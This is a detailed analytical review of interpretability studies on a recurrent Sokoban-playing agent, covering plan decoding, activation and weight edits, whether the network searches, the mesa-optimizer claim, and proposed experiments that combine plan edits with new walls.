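The wider test used moments from 512 levels when an arrow in the plan lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after the value on a neighbouring square had become negative. Taufeeque and colleagues again made the negative value positive, and counted the edit as a success if the arrow no longer weakened.

| Channels | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 ± 5.0 |
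| Short-term | 48.9 ± 3.3 |

If these are ordinary 95% margins for a percentage, the test covered roughly 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones. The researchers expected short-term channels to score lower because their negative values also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism and from heuristics that prevent deadlocks. Reversing one negative value would not remove those influences.

The long-term result is fairly strong evidence that negative neighbours erase distant parts of the plan, but it is weaker than the 85% score suggests. A positive neighbour strengthens an arrow through the extension filters regardless of what had been weakening it. Making some other neighbour positive by the same amount would be a useful control. The score also measures one arrow at a time, so it doesn't show how often the network went on to plan through an obstacle or how often the agent failed a level.

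### Making plans reach further

On large boards the network often fails because activation weakens as a route segment gets longer, and beyond about 10 to 15 squares too little remains to extend it. Training on 10×10 boards rarely required longer segments.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the weights applied to each layer's own hidden state and to that of the layer below. They tested the change on the 20×20 level with the junction at D1, on enlarged versions of that level, and on zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of long lanes. The unedited network fails zig-zag levels larger than 15×15 no matter how many thinking steps it gets.

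| Weights multiplied by | Zig-zag levels | Level with the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | solved up to 15×15 | solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 |
| 1.2 | solved up to 25×25 | solved up to 40×40 |
| 1.4 | not given | stuck in a wrong route at 40×40 |

Suppose the activation on each square of a segment is 80% as strong as on the square before. After 15 squares, 3.5% of the original strength remains. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the ratio to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with distance until the tanh function caps it.

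This may be why the larger factor, 1.4, caused problems. The 40×40 plan got stuck in a loop, the network could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and apparently at random. Fading is a problem on long routes, but it also eliminates bad ones, and a loop of arrows that strengthens itself never fades. The scaling also left the encoder's weights unchanged, so it strengthened the routes but not the part of the obstacle signal that comes directly from the encoder. The researchers don't test either explanation.

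Scaling lets the network's own planning run for longer, and the agent then solves levels that it would otherwise have failed. Unlike the other edits, scaling doesn't specify a route. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well. Even with the factor of 1.2, the arrows fade out again on much larger boards.

### Does the network search?

The published papers interpret these findings differently, but they don't come from two opposing groups. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote the Cambridge paper and both FAR.AI papers, and FAR.AI's position changed between 2024 and 2025.

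Bush and colleagues infer that their network plans by an evaluative search that runs forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, on several routes in parallel. Their evidence comes from watching decoded plans form in handmade levels. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor, but the box would then stop the agent from reaching the side it needs to push from next. Within a few ticks, the network replaces this route with a longer one that works. In another level, the network plans during the first three ticks to push two boxes to the left-most target. By the fifth, it has rerouted one of them, leaving that target for the box that can't reach any other. They take these changes as signs that the network predicts the consequences of its plans. They also cite plans that change after a wall appears during play.

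Even when researchers removed the agent from the board, the network planned routes from boxes to targets, which suggests that it searches for such routes wherever there are boxes and targets to connect. In some of these levels it later lost the plan, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They saw their network switch from one plan to another, but found no rival plans present at the same time and no comparison of values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

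As part of their evidence, the researchers trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. A probe that read the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, while one that read a single square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%. If the network gave each rival route its own value, the square-by-square probe might have shown different values along different routes, but the researchers saw no such pattern.

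The researchers think the whole-board probe was indirectly counting the squares that the agent would still step on. A probe that used only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well, at 95.2% to 99.5%, and an average is enough to recover a count. The count also nearly determines the value. With two boxes left to place and 20 steps to go, the remaining reward is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 points before discounting, and each extra step subtracts 0.1.

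However, the failed probe is weak evidence against search. The critic outputs one number for the whole position, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on that number to find a separate scale that the network uses to rank routes.

Their other evidence was that the number of thinking steps a level needs has little to do with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examines before solving it. This evidence is also weak, because A* examines positions one at a time, while the network grows many segments at once. The network's thinking time should therefore depend more on the length of the routes, and levels that need more thinking steps do tend to have longer optimal solutions.

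The cut-connections experiment then supplied much of what was missing in 2024, because it showed two routes active at the same time and the connections that select between them. The evaluation is still in dispute.

### Strength as value

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the arrows works as a learned value function. The slides use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function". Strength determines which route survives and when the network abandons one. Reaching a target strengthens a route and hitting a wall weakens it, and these effects spread along the route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension filters as a transition model because the filters encode where a box goes after each push.

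Arrow strength is a poor estimate of future reward, which is what a value function estimates in reinforcement learning. With two squares missing from each route, the arrows were stronger for the 13-square route than for the 7-square one. A fixed bias towards "down" can break a tie. The researchers also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. They acknowledge that the path channels don't capture length, and attribute the preference for short routes to the extension filters.

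But a search can find the shortest route without scoring length. Breadth-first search spreads out from the start one square at a time and takes the first route to reach the goal. The network's race between growing segments is similar, though less reliable. By the 2024 definition, the network generates partial plans and selects among them. It also evaluates them crudely, by whether they connect and whether they are blocked. That seems enough to call it a search, but not one that compares plans by how much reward they would bring.

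The mechanisms found so far don't account for everything that Bush and colleagues saw. The winner-takes-all connections act between different directions on the same square. Two boxes that approach one target from different sides may never cross the same square on the way, so some other computation must detect that they are heading for the same place. FAR.AI's network doesn't always detect this. The 2024 paper describes a level in which the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

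### The mesa-optimizer claim

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimization. The concern is that the learned goal may differ from the one training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network's internal planning process and learned value function settle the question of whether such systems exist. They also say that the learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward by ignoring its penalty for each step.

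How convincing this is depends on what counts as a goal. The network has one if it is enough to generate routes and keep those that connect a box to a target. By a stricter standard, it must represent an end that it keeps pursuing when its usual methods fail. The detour at D1 is some evidence of this, since the network dropped one route and found another to the same target. But the encoder marks the boxes and targets afresh on every tick, so a fixed procedure for connecting them would produce the same detour without any further representation of a goal.

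These edits changed which route won, how far a route could grow and whether a wall could cancel it, but the routes still led from boxes to targets. The mismatch that the researchers point to between the learned goal and the rewarded one concerns only which routes the network prefers, so on their account the boxes should finish in the same places under both goals.

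## How the agent revises its own plans when a route is blocked

The network also revises plans that nobody has edited. It drops routes that can't work, sends a box to a different target and finds a way round a wall that has just appeared. An edited plan may therefore disappear because the network revised it like any other bad plan, or last because the network tends to keep any route it has finished. Interpreting either result requires knowing what happens to unedited plans.

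Most of the evidence comes from an appendix where Bush and colleagues give five examples of each kind of behaviour, showing plans developing on handmade levels. They decoded the box arrows from one layer of their network, either after each of the first six ticks or at the end of each of the first six steps. Because they picked the examples to illustrate the behaviours and give no success rates, the examples show that the network can revise a plan in these ways, but not how often it does.

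### A push from a square the agent can't reach

This made-up level poses the same problem as the published corridor level mentioned earlier. The agent starts at S, B is a box, T is its target, and the dots and lowercase letters are floor.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  S  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  B  r  s  t  .  #
#  #  a  #  #  u  .  #
#  e  b  f  T  v  w  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The short route pushes the box four times, down to a and b, then right to f and T. The agent can make the first two pushes, but then it is at a, above the box. To push the box right it would have to stand at e, and the only way to e is through b, which the box now blocks. The agent can still walk round to f, but from there it can only push the box left into a corner. The route that works takes six pushes, right to r, s and t, down to u and v, then left to T.

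In the published level, the network drops the corridor route before the agent makes its second move. On that route, the box would have closed off a part of the board containing another box and target, and the agent would have lost access to both.

The short route fails because of where the agent would be after the second push. Every square on the route is open, and so is e, so the network can't find this problem just by checking the route for walls. In the other four examples, the first route also depends on a push that the agent can't make. One of these routes is present after the first tick and gone after the second.

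These changes suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but it might have chosen the longer route without checking the short one, for example because the longer route had longer straight stretches, which the filters in FAR.AI's network favour. A matched pair of levels could distinguish between these explanations. Changing the wall square above e to floor would make the short route work, because the agent could walk to e from above, and would leave the level otherwise almost the same. A network that kept the short route in the changed level but dropped it in the original would have to be sensitive to whether the agent can reach e.

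### Two boxes for one target

The network also revises plans in which each route is fine by itself but two of them conflict. In this made-up level, P and Q are boxes and L and M are targets.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  P  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  L  .  Q  .  .  M  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

Box P is against the left wall, so the agent can only push it up or down, and L is the only target it can reach. Box Q can reach target L in two pushes or target M in three. A plan that sends each box to its nearest target sends both to L. If Q gets there first, it is stuck in the corner and P has no target it can reach.

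The same conflict arises in the published level mentioned earlier, where the network takes until the fifth tick to reassign one of the two boxes to a different target. In another example, the reassignment takes one tick.

Here the agent changes which box goes to which target while keeping the same goal. If a box goes to a different target after an edit, the edit may only have created a conflict that the network resolved in its usual way.

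In both examples, only one of the two boxes could go elsewhere, and the network moved that one. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that a box on a target keeps other boxes out. A simpler process might produce the same choice, because the network also builds routes backwards from targets, and a route built back from M could only connect to Q. Something similar seems to happen in a third example, where a box leaves a contested target by joining a route that the network had already built to a free one. Even so, the examples don't show what makes Q's arrow towards M stronger than its arrow towards L.

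### How much plans change on ordinary levels

Handmade levels make revisions easy to see, but they don't show how much a plan normally changes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) measured this on hard Boxoban levels. They looked at steps where the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, and compared them with other steps taken equally far into a level.

| | Steps in circles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
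| Accuracy of the decoded plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The plan grows throughout, and it improves fastest when it is poor. Even on ordinary steps, it gains about seven squares in five steps. A plan decoded five steps after an edit is therefore likely to look different even if the edit had no effect. On one benchmark level, the decoded plan also changes route after first sending a box down and to the right.

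The same paper gives a rough idea of how much two unedited games can differ. Whenever the agent was about to walk in a circle, the researchers held it still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, so in up to 40% the path changed sooner even though nobody had edited the plan. A changed path is therefore weak evidence that an edit had an effect, unless the path changes in the way the edit specified, as it did in the shortcut levels.

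### Adding a wall during play

Bush and colleagues also changed the board itself in five levels. After the agent's first step, they added a wall square that blocked the planned route from a box to its target. In all five levels, the network formed a new route within the next five steps. In one level, it had planned to push a central box down to a target. With the wall in the way, it planned to push the box left, down and then right. In another, the new route went right, down, left and then up.

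Five successes in five levels are limited evidence that the network reliably finds the detour. A network that found it only 55% of the time would succeed in all five levels of a random sample about one time in twenty, and these levels were not randomly sampled.

The network may have found the detour without recognising that its old plan had failed, since a network that made a new plan from the current board at each step would find it too. The examples do show that the old arrows didn't stop a new route from forming. In FAR.AI's network, negative values at walls erase the arrows that lead into them, and the Cambridge network may do something similar.

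All five walls appeared after the first step, when the plan was only three ticks old. The agent might have more trouble giving up a route it has held for ten steps. None of the tests combined a new wall with an edit, so they show only how the network handles plans it formed itself.

### Removing a wall during play

In another five levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall square to open a shorter route. The old route still worked, so the network had to replace a good plan with a better one. It did so in three of the five.

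| Wall removed after | Planned route | Shorter route | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | up, right, down | right | yes |
| Step 1 | around the wall | down | yes |
| Step 2 | left, up, right | right, up | yes |
| Step 2 | up and around the wall | not specified | no |
| Step 3 | right, up, left, down | left, up | no |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network represents some routes as complete and stops searching for those boxes. This would fit the timing, since the two shortcuts it ignored opened later, when more of its routes would have been finished. But even if timing made no difference, both failures would come this late one time in five. The published plans also stop at the sixth step, which left only three steps to see a change in the level where the wall disappeared last.

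Timing could also explain why the network did better with added walls than with removed ones. All the added walls appeared after the first step, and the network also responded to both walls that were removed at that point. The network may plausibly abandon a blocked route more easily than one that is merely too long, but we can't establish that from these ten levels.

The network probably ignored the shortcuts because the old route survived in its recurrent state and kept the new one from forming. A network that planned afresh at each step would treat the board as if the wall had never been there, and would presumably find the shorter route. One could test this explanation by erasing the network's memory, showing it the altered board, and checking whether it plans the shorter route.

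The winner-takes-all competition that Taufeeque and colleagues found in FAR.AI's network could produce this effect without a separate marker for completed routes. A new route starts as a short segment, which a finished route is strong enough to suppress.

A proper test of the conjecture would remove the wall at different times in the same level and record whether the old route was already connected from box to target. Routes normally become more complete as time passes, so the test would need detours of different lengths to separate the effect of completeness from that of elapsed time. After four ticks, for example, a short detour might be finished while a long one still has a gap. If the conjecture is right, the network should ignore the shortcut when the detour is finished and take it when there is still a gap.

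A further experiment could test whether the network keeps a finished route because it marks the route as complete or because the route's arrows are strong. The researchers would weaken all the arrows on the route by the same factor just as the wall disappears. The route would still be complete, so if the network switched to the shortcut, the strength of the old arrows must have been preventing the switch.

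### More boxes than in training

Adding boxes also takes the agent outside its training. In 2019, in the first work on these networks, Guez and colleagues tested agents trained on four boxes on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. The performance of the one-layer DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5%, and that of the 2017 imagination-based agent had fallen by 34% in the same setup.

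Bush and colleagues later looked at the plans in three levels with five boxes and two with six. The arrows still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. The researchers argue that this is expected of a network that searches for such routes, because an extra box is just another place to search from.

FAR.AI's network can also handle extra boxes on larger boards, but much less reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on a public collection of Sokoban levels, with the probe replacing the output head and a limit of 1,000 steps per level.

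| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and three to four times as many boxes.

In all these tests the extra boxes were there from the start, so the network could take them into account from its first tick. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone put a box in the agent's way during play. Such a box would interrupt an existing plan, as a new wall does, but the agent might be able to push it aside.

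The seven-box result may still be indirect evidence that the network can resolve conflicts between routes. Four boxes make 6 pairs that could compete for a target or get in each other's way, and seven make 21. If the network were bad at resolving these conflicts, its success rate would probably fall by more than 3.5%. Unlike the decoded examples, this evidence comes from a measured success rate.

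### Levels without the agent

Bush and colleagues found that the network also plans box routes when there is no agent on the board, so it doesn't need to know where the agent is to start planning.

In the corridor example, the short route fails because of where the agent would end up. The network might detect this by tracing the agent's movements from its current position, or by using only the square where the agent must stand to make each push. Removing the agent from the level would help show which. If the network still dropped the short route, it couldn't be relying on the agent's current position.

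In some of these levels, the network lost its plan after many steps. The missing agent may have caused this, or the long wait may have, because the board rarely stays the same for many steps in ordinary play. Holding the agent still for equally long in a normal level would show whether plans fade there too. If they do, researchers who insert a plan and then make the agent wait would need to compare that plan with an unedited one of the same age before concluding that the network had rejected the edit.

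## Trying to change which box or target comes next

The edits so far changed how boxes and the agent would move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also tried to change which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next, choices that are closer to its aims. These edits had very little effect, even less than edits to single walking directions on the same hard levels.

### Two more probes

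The next-box probe should output 1 on the square of the box the agent will move next, and 0 on every other square. The next-target probe does the same for the target where the agent will next put a box. Taufeeque and colleagues trained both with logistic regression on the same hard levels as the direction probes. They chose the training settings that gave the best F1 score on a held-out 20% of the data.

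| Probe | F1 (%) | α | Average success (%) | Best-case success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next box | 74.2 ± 0.4 | 40 | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 15.1 ± 2.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 ± 0.5 | 30 | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 13.2 ± 2.0 |

The next-target probe may hardly have detected the agent's choice. Its F1 score was 54.3%, which a probe could also reach by ignoring the plan and marking every unfilled target. If the agent spent equal time with four, three, two and one targets left, such a probe would mark ten squares over four such boards, and four of the ten would be correct. It would find every true case with 40% of its marks correct, so its F1 score would be 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 57%. If all four targets were always open, its score would be 40%.

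Roughly the same calculation applies to boxes, so the next-box probe's 74.2% is clearly better than marking every box that is not yet on a target. But part of that score could come from detecting that the agent is standing beside a box. Taufeeque and colleagues compared a different probe, which detects whether the agent is walking in a circle, with one that always answers yes, but they give no such baseline for the next-box and next-target probes.

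### What the edits achieved

To make the agent choose another box, the researchers raised the next-box score on that box's square to α, using the same smallest-change formula as for directions. They did the same with targets. They define success only generally, as the agent's action changing to match the edit, which here presumably means that the agent went on to move the chosen box or fill the chosen target.

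The best-case scores again add little to the averages. If three independent attempts each succeeded at the average rate, at least one would succeed 15.6% of the time for boxes and 13.2% of the time for targets, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed.

Even the average success rates could arise because the edits disrupt the agent. If an edit confused the agent in one case out of six, and the agent then moved one of the three other boxes at random, the average success rate would be about 5.6%. The researchers report no test with random vectors, so the probes' real influence might be close to zero.

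Two details of the method could also have kept the scores low. The formula raises the score of the new box, but the paper mentions no step that lowers the score of the old one, so the network may have had two boxes marked as next. The paper also doesn't specify how long the researchers kept each edit in place. A changed direction can affect the next move, but the agent may have to walk ten steps to reach a different box, so an edit made only once would have to last through about thirty ticks of replanning.

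### Where the order of the boxes might be stored

In this made-up level, the agent starts at S, P and Q are boxes, L and M are targets, and a and b are floor:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  L  P  a  S  b  Q  M  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The agent can push P onto L and then Q onto M, or the other way round. Either order takes six moves. Before the first move, the labels are:

| | P first | Q first |
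|---|---|---|
| Box next pushed off P | to the left | to the left |
| Box next pushed off Q | to the right | to the right |
| Agent next leaves S | to the left | to the right |
| Agent next leaves P | to the right | NEVER |
| Agent next leaves Q | NEVER | to the left |
| Next box | P | Q |
| Next target | L | M |

The box arrows are the same in both orders, so the box-direction edits couldn't change the order here, even though they had the strongest effect on this network. The agent's arrows differ on three squares, but a next-box edit that favours Q changes the activations on only one of them.

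One explanation for the weak effect is that the next-box probe reads a by-product of the route. It could find the next box by detecting that the agent's planned path leads there, or that the box's pushes are in the channels for the near future. If so, strengthening that signal at Q would not redirect the path. In their path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Their notes on individual channels mention the next target only once, for a channel that mainly marks upward pushes due in the next five to ten steps and also marks the next target, but "not always". Strengthening that channel at a target could also add an upward push to the plan.

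The researchers could test this explanation in the level above by changing the agent's arrow at S from left to right and leaving the next-box signal alone. If the agent's plan changed and the probe then switched from P to Q without any edit to that signal, the probe would be following the route.

Alternatively, the network may store the choice but spread it over the board. This is close to the researchers' explanation, that the squares they left unedited contradicted the edit. A fairer test on the level above would change all three agent arrows, add the mark at Q and remove the one at P. If these changes worked together but not individually, the information would probably be spread out.

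Alternatively, the network may not store the choice separately from the route. It could plan the pushes for every box and let the agent start with whichever is easiest to reach. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this behaviour, because they don't know how or when the network switches between boxes. There would then be no stored choice to edit, but if the choice depends mainly on distance, moving the agent from S to b after it has planned to push P first should make it start with Q.

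The published results don't show which explanation is right. The low score for agent-direction edits is consistent with all of them, because the order of the boxes shows up mainly in how the agent walks.

### A different target can serve the same end

Even if these edits had worked every time, they would not have changed the agent's goal. Pushing Q before P in the level above changes only the order. On a more open board, an agent made to fill M next could push Q there first or push P there instead. The second option changes which box goes to which target, but the next-target label is the same in both cases.

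Four boxes and four targets can be paired in 24 ways. Walls rule some out, but every pairing that the agent can complete earns the same 14 points before step penalties, as long as the agent never pushes a box off a target. The agent also reassigns boxes by itself when two planned routes lead to the same target, and it would be odd to say that its final goal changes each time.

Bush and colleagues describe the goal of their network's planning in similarly general terms, as finding feasible routes from boxes to targets. On this account, the goal isn't specific to any box or target, so sending a box to a different target doesn't change the goal.

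The next-target experiment could not have shown that an edit gave the agent a new final goal, because all the alternatives it tested were real targets. Directing a box to an ordinary floor square would be more informative. If the agent pushed the box there and then to a target, the edit would only have added a detour. If the agent left the box on the floor square, it might have acquired a new final goal, but it might also have mistaken the square for a target.

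### The channels that mark targets

Some channels mark where the targets are, so they look like a natural place to try changing which box or target comes next. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues put eight channels in their "entity" group. Most of these mark targets, and some of those also mark boxes or the agent. One channel in the top layer marks the boxes and targets that are still unsolved. The 2024 paper reports an F1 score of 92.8% for this channel, and 93.0% for identifying solved targets when its sign is reversed.

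In the top layer, a different channel maps the targets best, with an F1 score of 97.8%. The path-channel paper lists it as a combined path channel instead of an entity channel because it also weakly represents where boxes will go. Editing only the eight entity channels would therefore leave a nearly perfect map of the real targets in place.

The entity channels mostly describe the current board. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted them with a correlation of 76.7% from current and future features together, and 70.7% from the five current features alone. But for the box-movement channels, most of the correlation depended on future moves. So the entity channels look more like the network's information about the level than a record of its plan.

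Neither research group reports an edit that creates, moves or erases a target inside the network. The closest test is an ablation of one middle-layer channel that marks targets, boxes and the agent's future squares. Taufeeque and colleagues note that removing it changed 18 of 20 levels, which suggests the channel matters, but they don't describe how the levels changed. The ablation also removed information about boxes and the agent's path.

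### A false target as a false observation

To make the network treat floor square X as a target instead of the real target T, researchers could copy the activations that mark T as a target over to X and erase them at T. However, the encoder would soon start restoring the old marks from the real board, so the researchers would have to renew the edit constantly. Even then, the network might still plan routes to T, because the encoder also starts route segments at targets directly, without needing the entity channels.

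Erasing the marks could also have an unintended effect. Without the target channels to help stop a route at T, the network might still use T to start the route but plan to push a box through T and beyond.

A more complete edit would replace the encoder's output with its output for a picture that shows the target at X. The network receives information about the level only through the encoder, so with the same memory, this edit would have the same effect as showing the network the altered picture. If the agent then pushed a box to X, it would still be trying to put boxes on targets, but with false information about where the targets are.

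Partial edits to the target channels may work similarly. Researchers could check by running an edited network on the real board and an unedited one on a board with the target moved from T to X. If the two agents behaved alike, the edit probably changed only what the network represents about the board. To show that the edit gave the agent a new goal, the agent would have to try to leave a box on X while the network still represented T as a target and X as floor.

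It is not obvious that any change to this network's activations could make it pursue something other than getting boxes onto targets. If the network applies a fixed procedure for connecting boxes to whatever squares are marked as targets, the preference for targets is in its weights, and the activations only determine where the procedure applies. Changing that preference would then mean changing the weights, for example so that routes extended backward from some other kind of square. Researchers have changed the weights of FAR.AI's network to alter how routes compete and how far they extend, but those edits did not change the role of the targets.

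### An agent with more than one thing to do

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar attempt in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which an agent gathers items, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. The researcher trained linear probes to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, so they gave no evidence that the agent represented these goals separately from what it could see. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed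 most back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copies at the new tasks. The researcher thinks this probably strengthened task-specific reflexes rather than redirecting any long-range planning. The result therefore doesn't show that this method could give a planner like the DRC a new goal, and there are few other goals to try in Sokoban, which rewards only one.

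## Testing an edited plan with new obstacles

Researchers have edited the agent's plan and changed the board in separate experiments. Editing the plan and then adding an obstacle in the same game could show whether the edit gave the agent a new goal or only changed some of its planned moves.

None of the three main studies combines plan editing with new obstacles. Bush and colleagues added walls only when the plan was unedited. In their path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reversed the signal from a wall, but the wall had been there from the start. A follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), also treats the two separately. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the Cambridge group's research question, but withheld the group's findings. They compared the teams' reports with a list of 11 findings from the original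 paper, which lists revising a plan and editing a plan separately. The teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average, and did better at decoding plans than at changing them.

No published experiment seems to combine editing an agent's plan with adding a new obstacle. The test described here is therefore a proposal, and its predictions are inferences from the earlier results.

### One target, two routes

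In this made-up level, the agent starts at S, B is a box and T is its target. The other three boxes are already on targets in a walled-off part of the board, which the diagram leaves out.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  b  c  d  e  .  #
#  .  a  #  #  f  .  #
#  .  B  x  y  T  .  #
#  .  S  .  .  .  .  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The short route takes five moves, in which the agent walks round to the left of the box and pushes it through x and y to T. The long route takes eleven moves, seven of them pushes, in which the agent pushes the box up to b, right to e and down to T.

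The researchers hold the agent still while they edit the plan, so that it has a complete route before it touches the box:

| Steps | Edit | Board | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | "up" at B, NEVER at x and y | original | Does the long route form? |
| 6–7 | none | original | Does it last without the edit? |
| 8–12 | none | wall at d | How does the plan change? |
| 13 onwards | none | wall at d | What does the agent do? |

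By the end of step 7, the decoded plan should have "up" at B and a, "right" at b, c and d, and "down" at e and f. The wall then blocks this route.

An agent that can revise the edited plan should drop the long route, step left from S and solve the level in five moves. In FAR.AI's network, the negative value at the new wall should spread back through c, b and a, weakening the "up" arrow on the box. The short route, with only three pushes, should then reappear quickly.

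An agent that had stored the edited plan as a fixed list of moves would behave differently. It would go up, up, left, up and right, and the fifth move would push the box to c. The box would then have walls to its right and below it, so it could never move again. The agent would try to push right twice more, without effect.

### Why this level can't reveal a new end

Both routes lead to T, so the agent's behaviour would not show whether the edit had changed its goal. If the edit had replaced the general goal of getting every box onto a target with the narrower goal of getting this particular box onto T, the agent would still take the long route while it was open and the short one once the wall appeared.

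If every usable route finishes at the same target, the level can separate an agent that adapts from one that doesn't, but it can't show which goal the agent is adapting towards. Making the detour longer or adding more walls wouldn't change this. Identifying the goal requires a level where the possible goals call for different moves.

### Two free targets

This second made-up level has two boxes, P and Q, and two free targets, L and M. The letters u, v and w mark floor squares that matter later.

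```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  S  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  P  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  v  #
#  .  L  w  .  Q  .  u  M  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The easy solution is to push P down to L and Q right to M, which takes nine moves. The agent can also swap the targets in 17 moves by pushing P right along its row and down through v to M, then Q left to L.

The edit makes the swap by writing "right" at P, "left" at Q and NEVER on the remaining squares of the two easy routes. The schedule is the same as before, except that the new wall appears at v in some games and at w in others.

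A wall at v blocks P's route to M, but the agent can still push P down to u and then right onto M, and the swap still takes 17 moves. If the agent has no reason to prefer M for P, it should go back to the nine-move solution. If something other than the arrows assigns P to M, it should find the new route. The wall is directly above M, where the edited route's last arrow is, because a wall further back would leave a row of old arrows leading into M. The agent might follow these arrows and push P onto M even if the network had stored no preference for M.

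A wall at w cuts Q off from L, so M is the only target Q can still reach. The agent can still put P on M, but then it can't solve the level. This is the case that can reveal a change in the agent's end, because the agent has to choose between filling both targets and putting P on M.

The predictions for both levels are:

| What the edit changed | First level, wall at d | Second level, wall at v | Second level, wall at w |
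|---|---|---|---|
| The route, with the old end | box takes the short route | P to L, Q to M | P to L, Q to M |
| The assignment, with the old end | box takes the short route | P to M through u, Q to L | P to L, Q to M |
| The end (a particular box on a particular target) | box takes the short route | P to M through u, Q to L | P to M, Q without a target |
| Only a fixed sequence of moves | box stuck at c | P stuck above v | P to M, Q stopped at w |
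| Nothing specific, because the edit damaged the network | no consistent result | no consistent result | no consistent result |

No single column distinguishes all five. For example, a wall at w alone would not distinguish a changed end from a fixed sequence, because P goes to M in both cases.

An agent whose end has not changed could also produce the result predicted for a changed end, leaving Q without a target, because it failed to detect a conflict. After the wall appears at w, P and Q both need M. The Cambridge network resolved some conflicts of this kind within a few ticks but others only at a later step, and FAR.AI's network sometimes never resolves them. The result would therefore be evidence of a new end only if the same network usually resolved the conflict when it had made the plan itself.

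Even then, the new goal would be modest, because M is a real target. But this result would show more than the next-target edits could, because the agent would be giving up on solving the level to reach that goal.

### Stopping the edit before the wall appears

In the published shortcut experiments, the NEVER vectors stayed on the short route until the level ended. In this test, the edit has to stop before the new obstacle appears. In the first level, x and y are the only way back once d is blocked, so if the vectors were still on those squares, an agent that failed to return might just be responding to them.

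The edit's effect also has to wear off. If the gate *f* stayed at 0.9, about half of the last vector added would remain in the cell state after two steps without the edit. Researchers could compare the NEVER scores at x and y with those of an unedited agent that had planned the long route by itself, and wait longer if the edited agent's scores were still higher.

However, the edited plan to take the long route may not last until the wall appears, since FAR.AI's agent usually returned to a better plan after an edit ended. If it doesn't last, the game can't show how the agent handles a blocked edited plan. The researchers should report how often this happens rather than drop those games, because the remaining games will be those in which the edit worked unusually well. If it happens nearly every time, they could lengthen the short route until the two are about equal. An inserted plan did last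 in the one published level where the alternatives were equally good.

### How many ticks to allow

If the wait is too short, a network that replans slowly would look like one that can't replan. In the published examples, both networks found a way around a wall within 15 ticks, so 15 ticks seems a reasonable minimum on boards of ordinary size. The conflict in the second level may need more.

FAR.AI's agent did slightly worse with more than sixteen thinking steps, so waiting too long may also hurt performance. The schedule above holds the agent still for only twelve steps.

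In some games, the agent should be free to move as soon as the wall appears. In the first level, the push that makes the level unsolvable is the fifth move, so the network gets 15 ticks with the wall in view before it has to choose that move. An agent that starts along the long route and then turns back is also revising its plan, just later, and holding it still for the whole period would hide this.

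### Keeping the level solvable

The new wall must leave a solution, or failure tells us nothing. In the first level this depends on where the box is:

| Box when the wall appears at d | Moves needed to solve the level |
|---|---|
| B | 5 |
| a | 10 |
| b | 11 |
| c | impossible |

In the second level, P can't reach L once it touches the right-hand wall, because it can then only move up and down. If w closes after that, the agent can't solve the level, whatever end it has.

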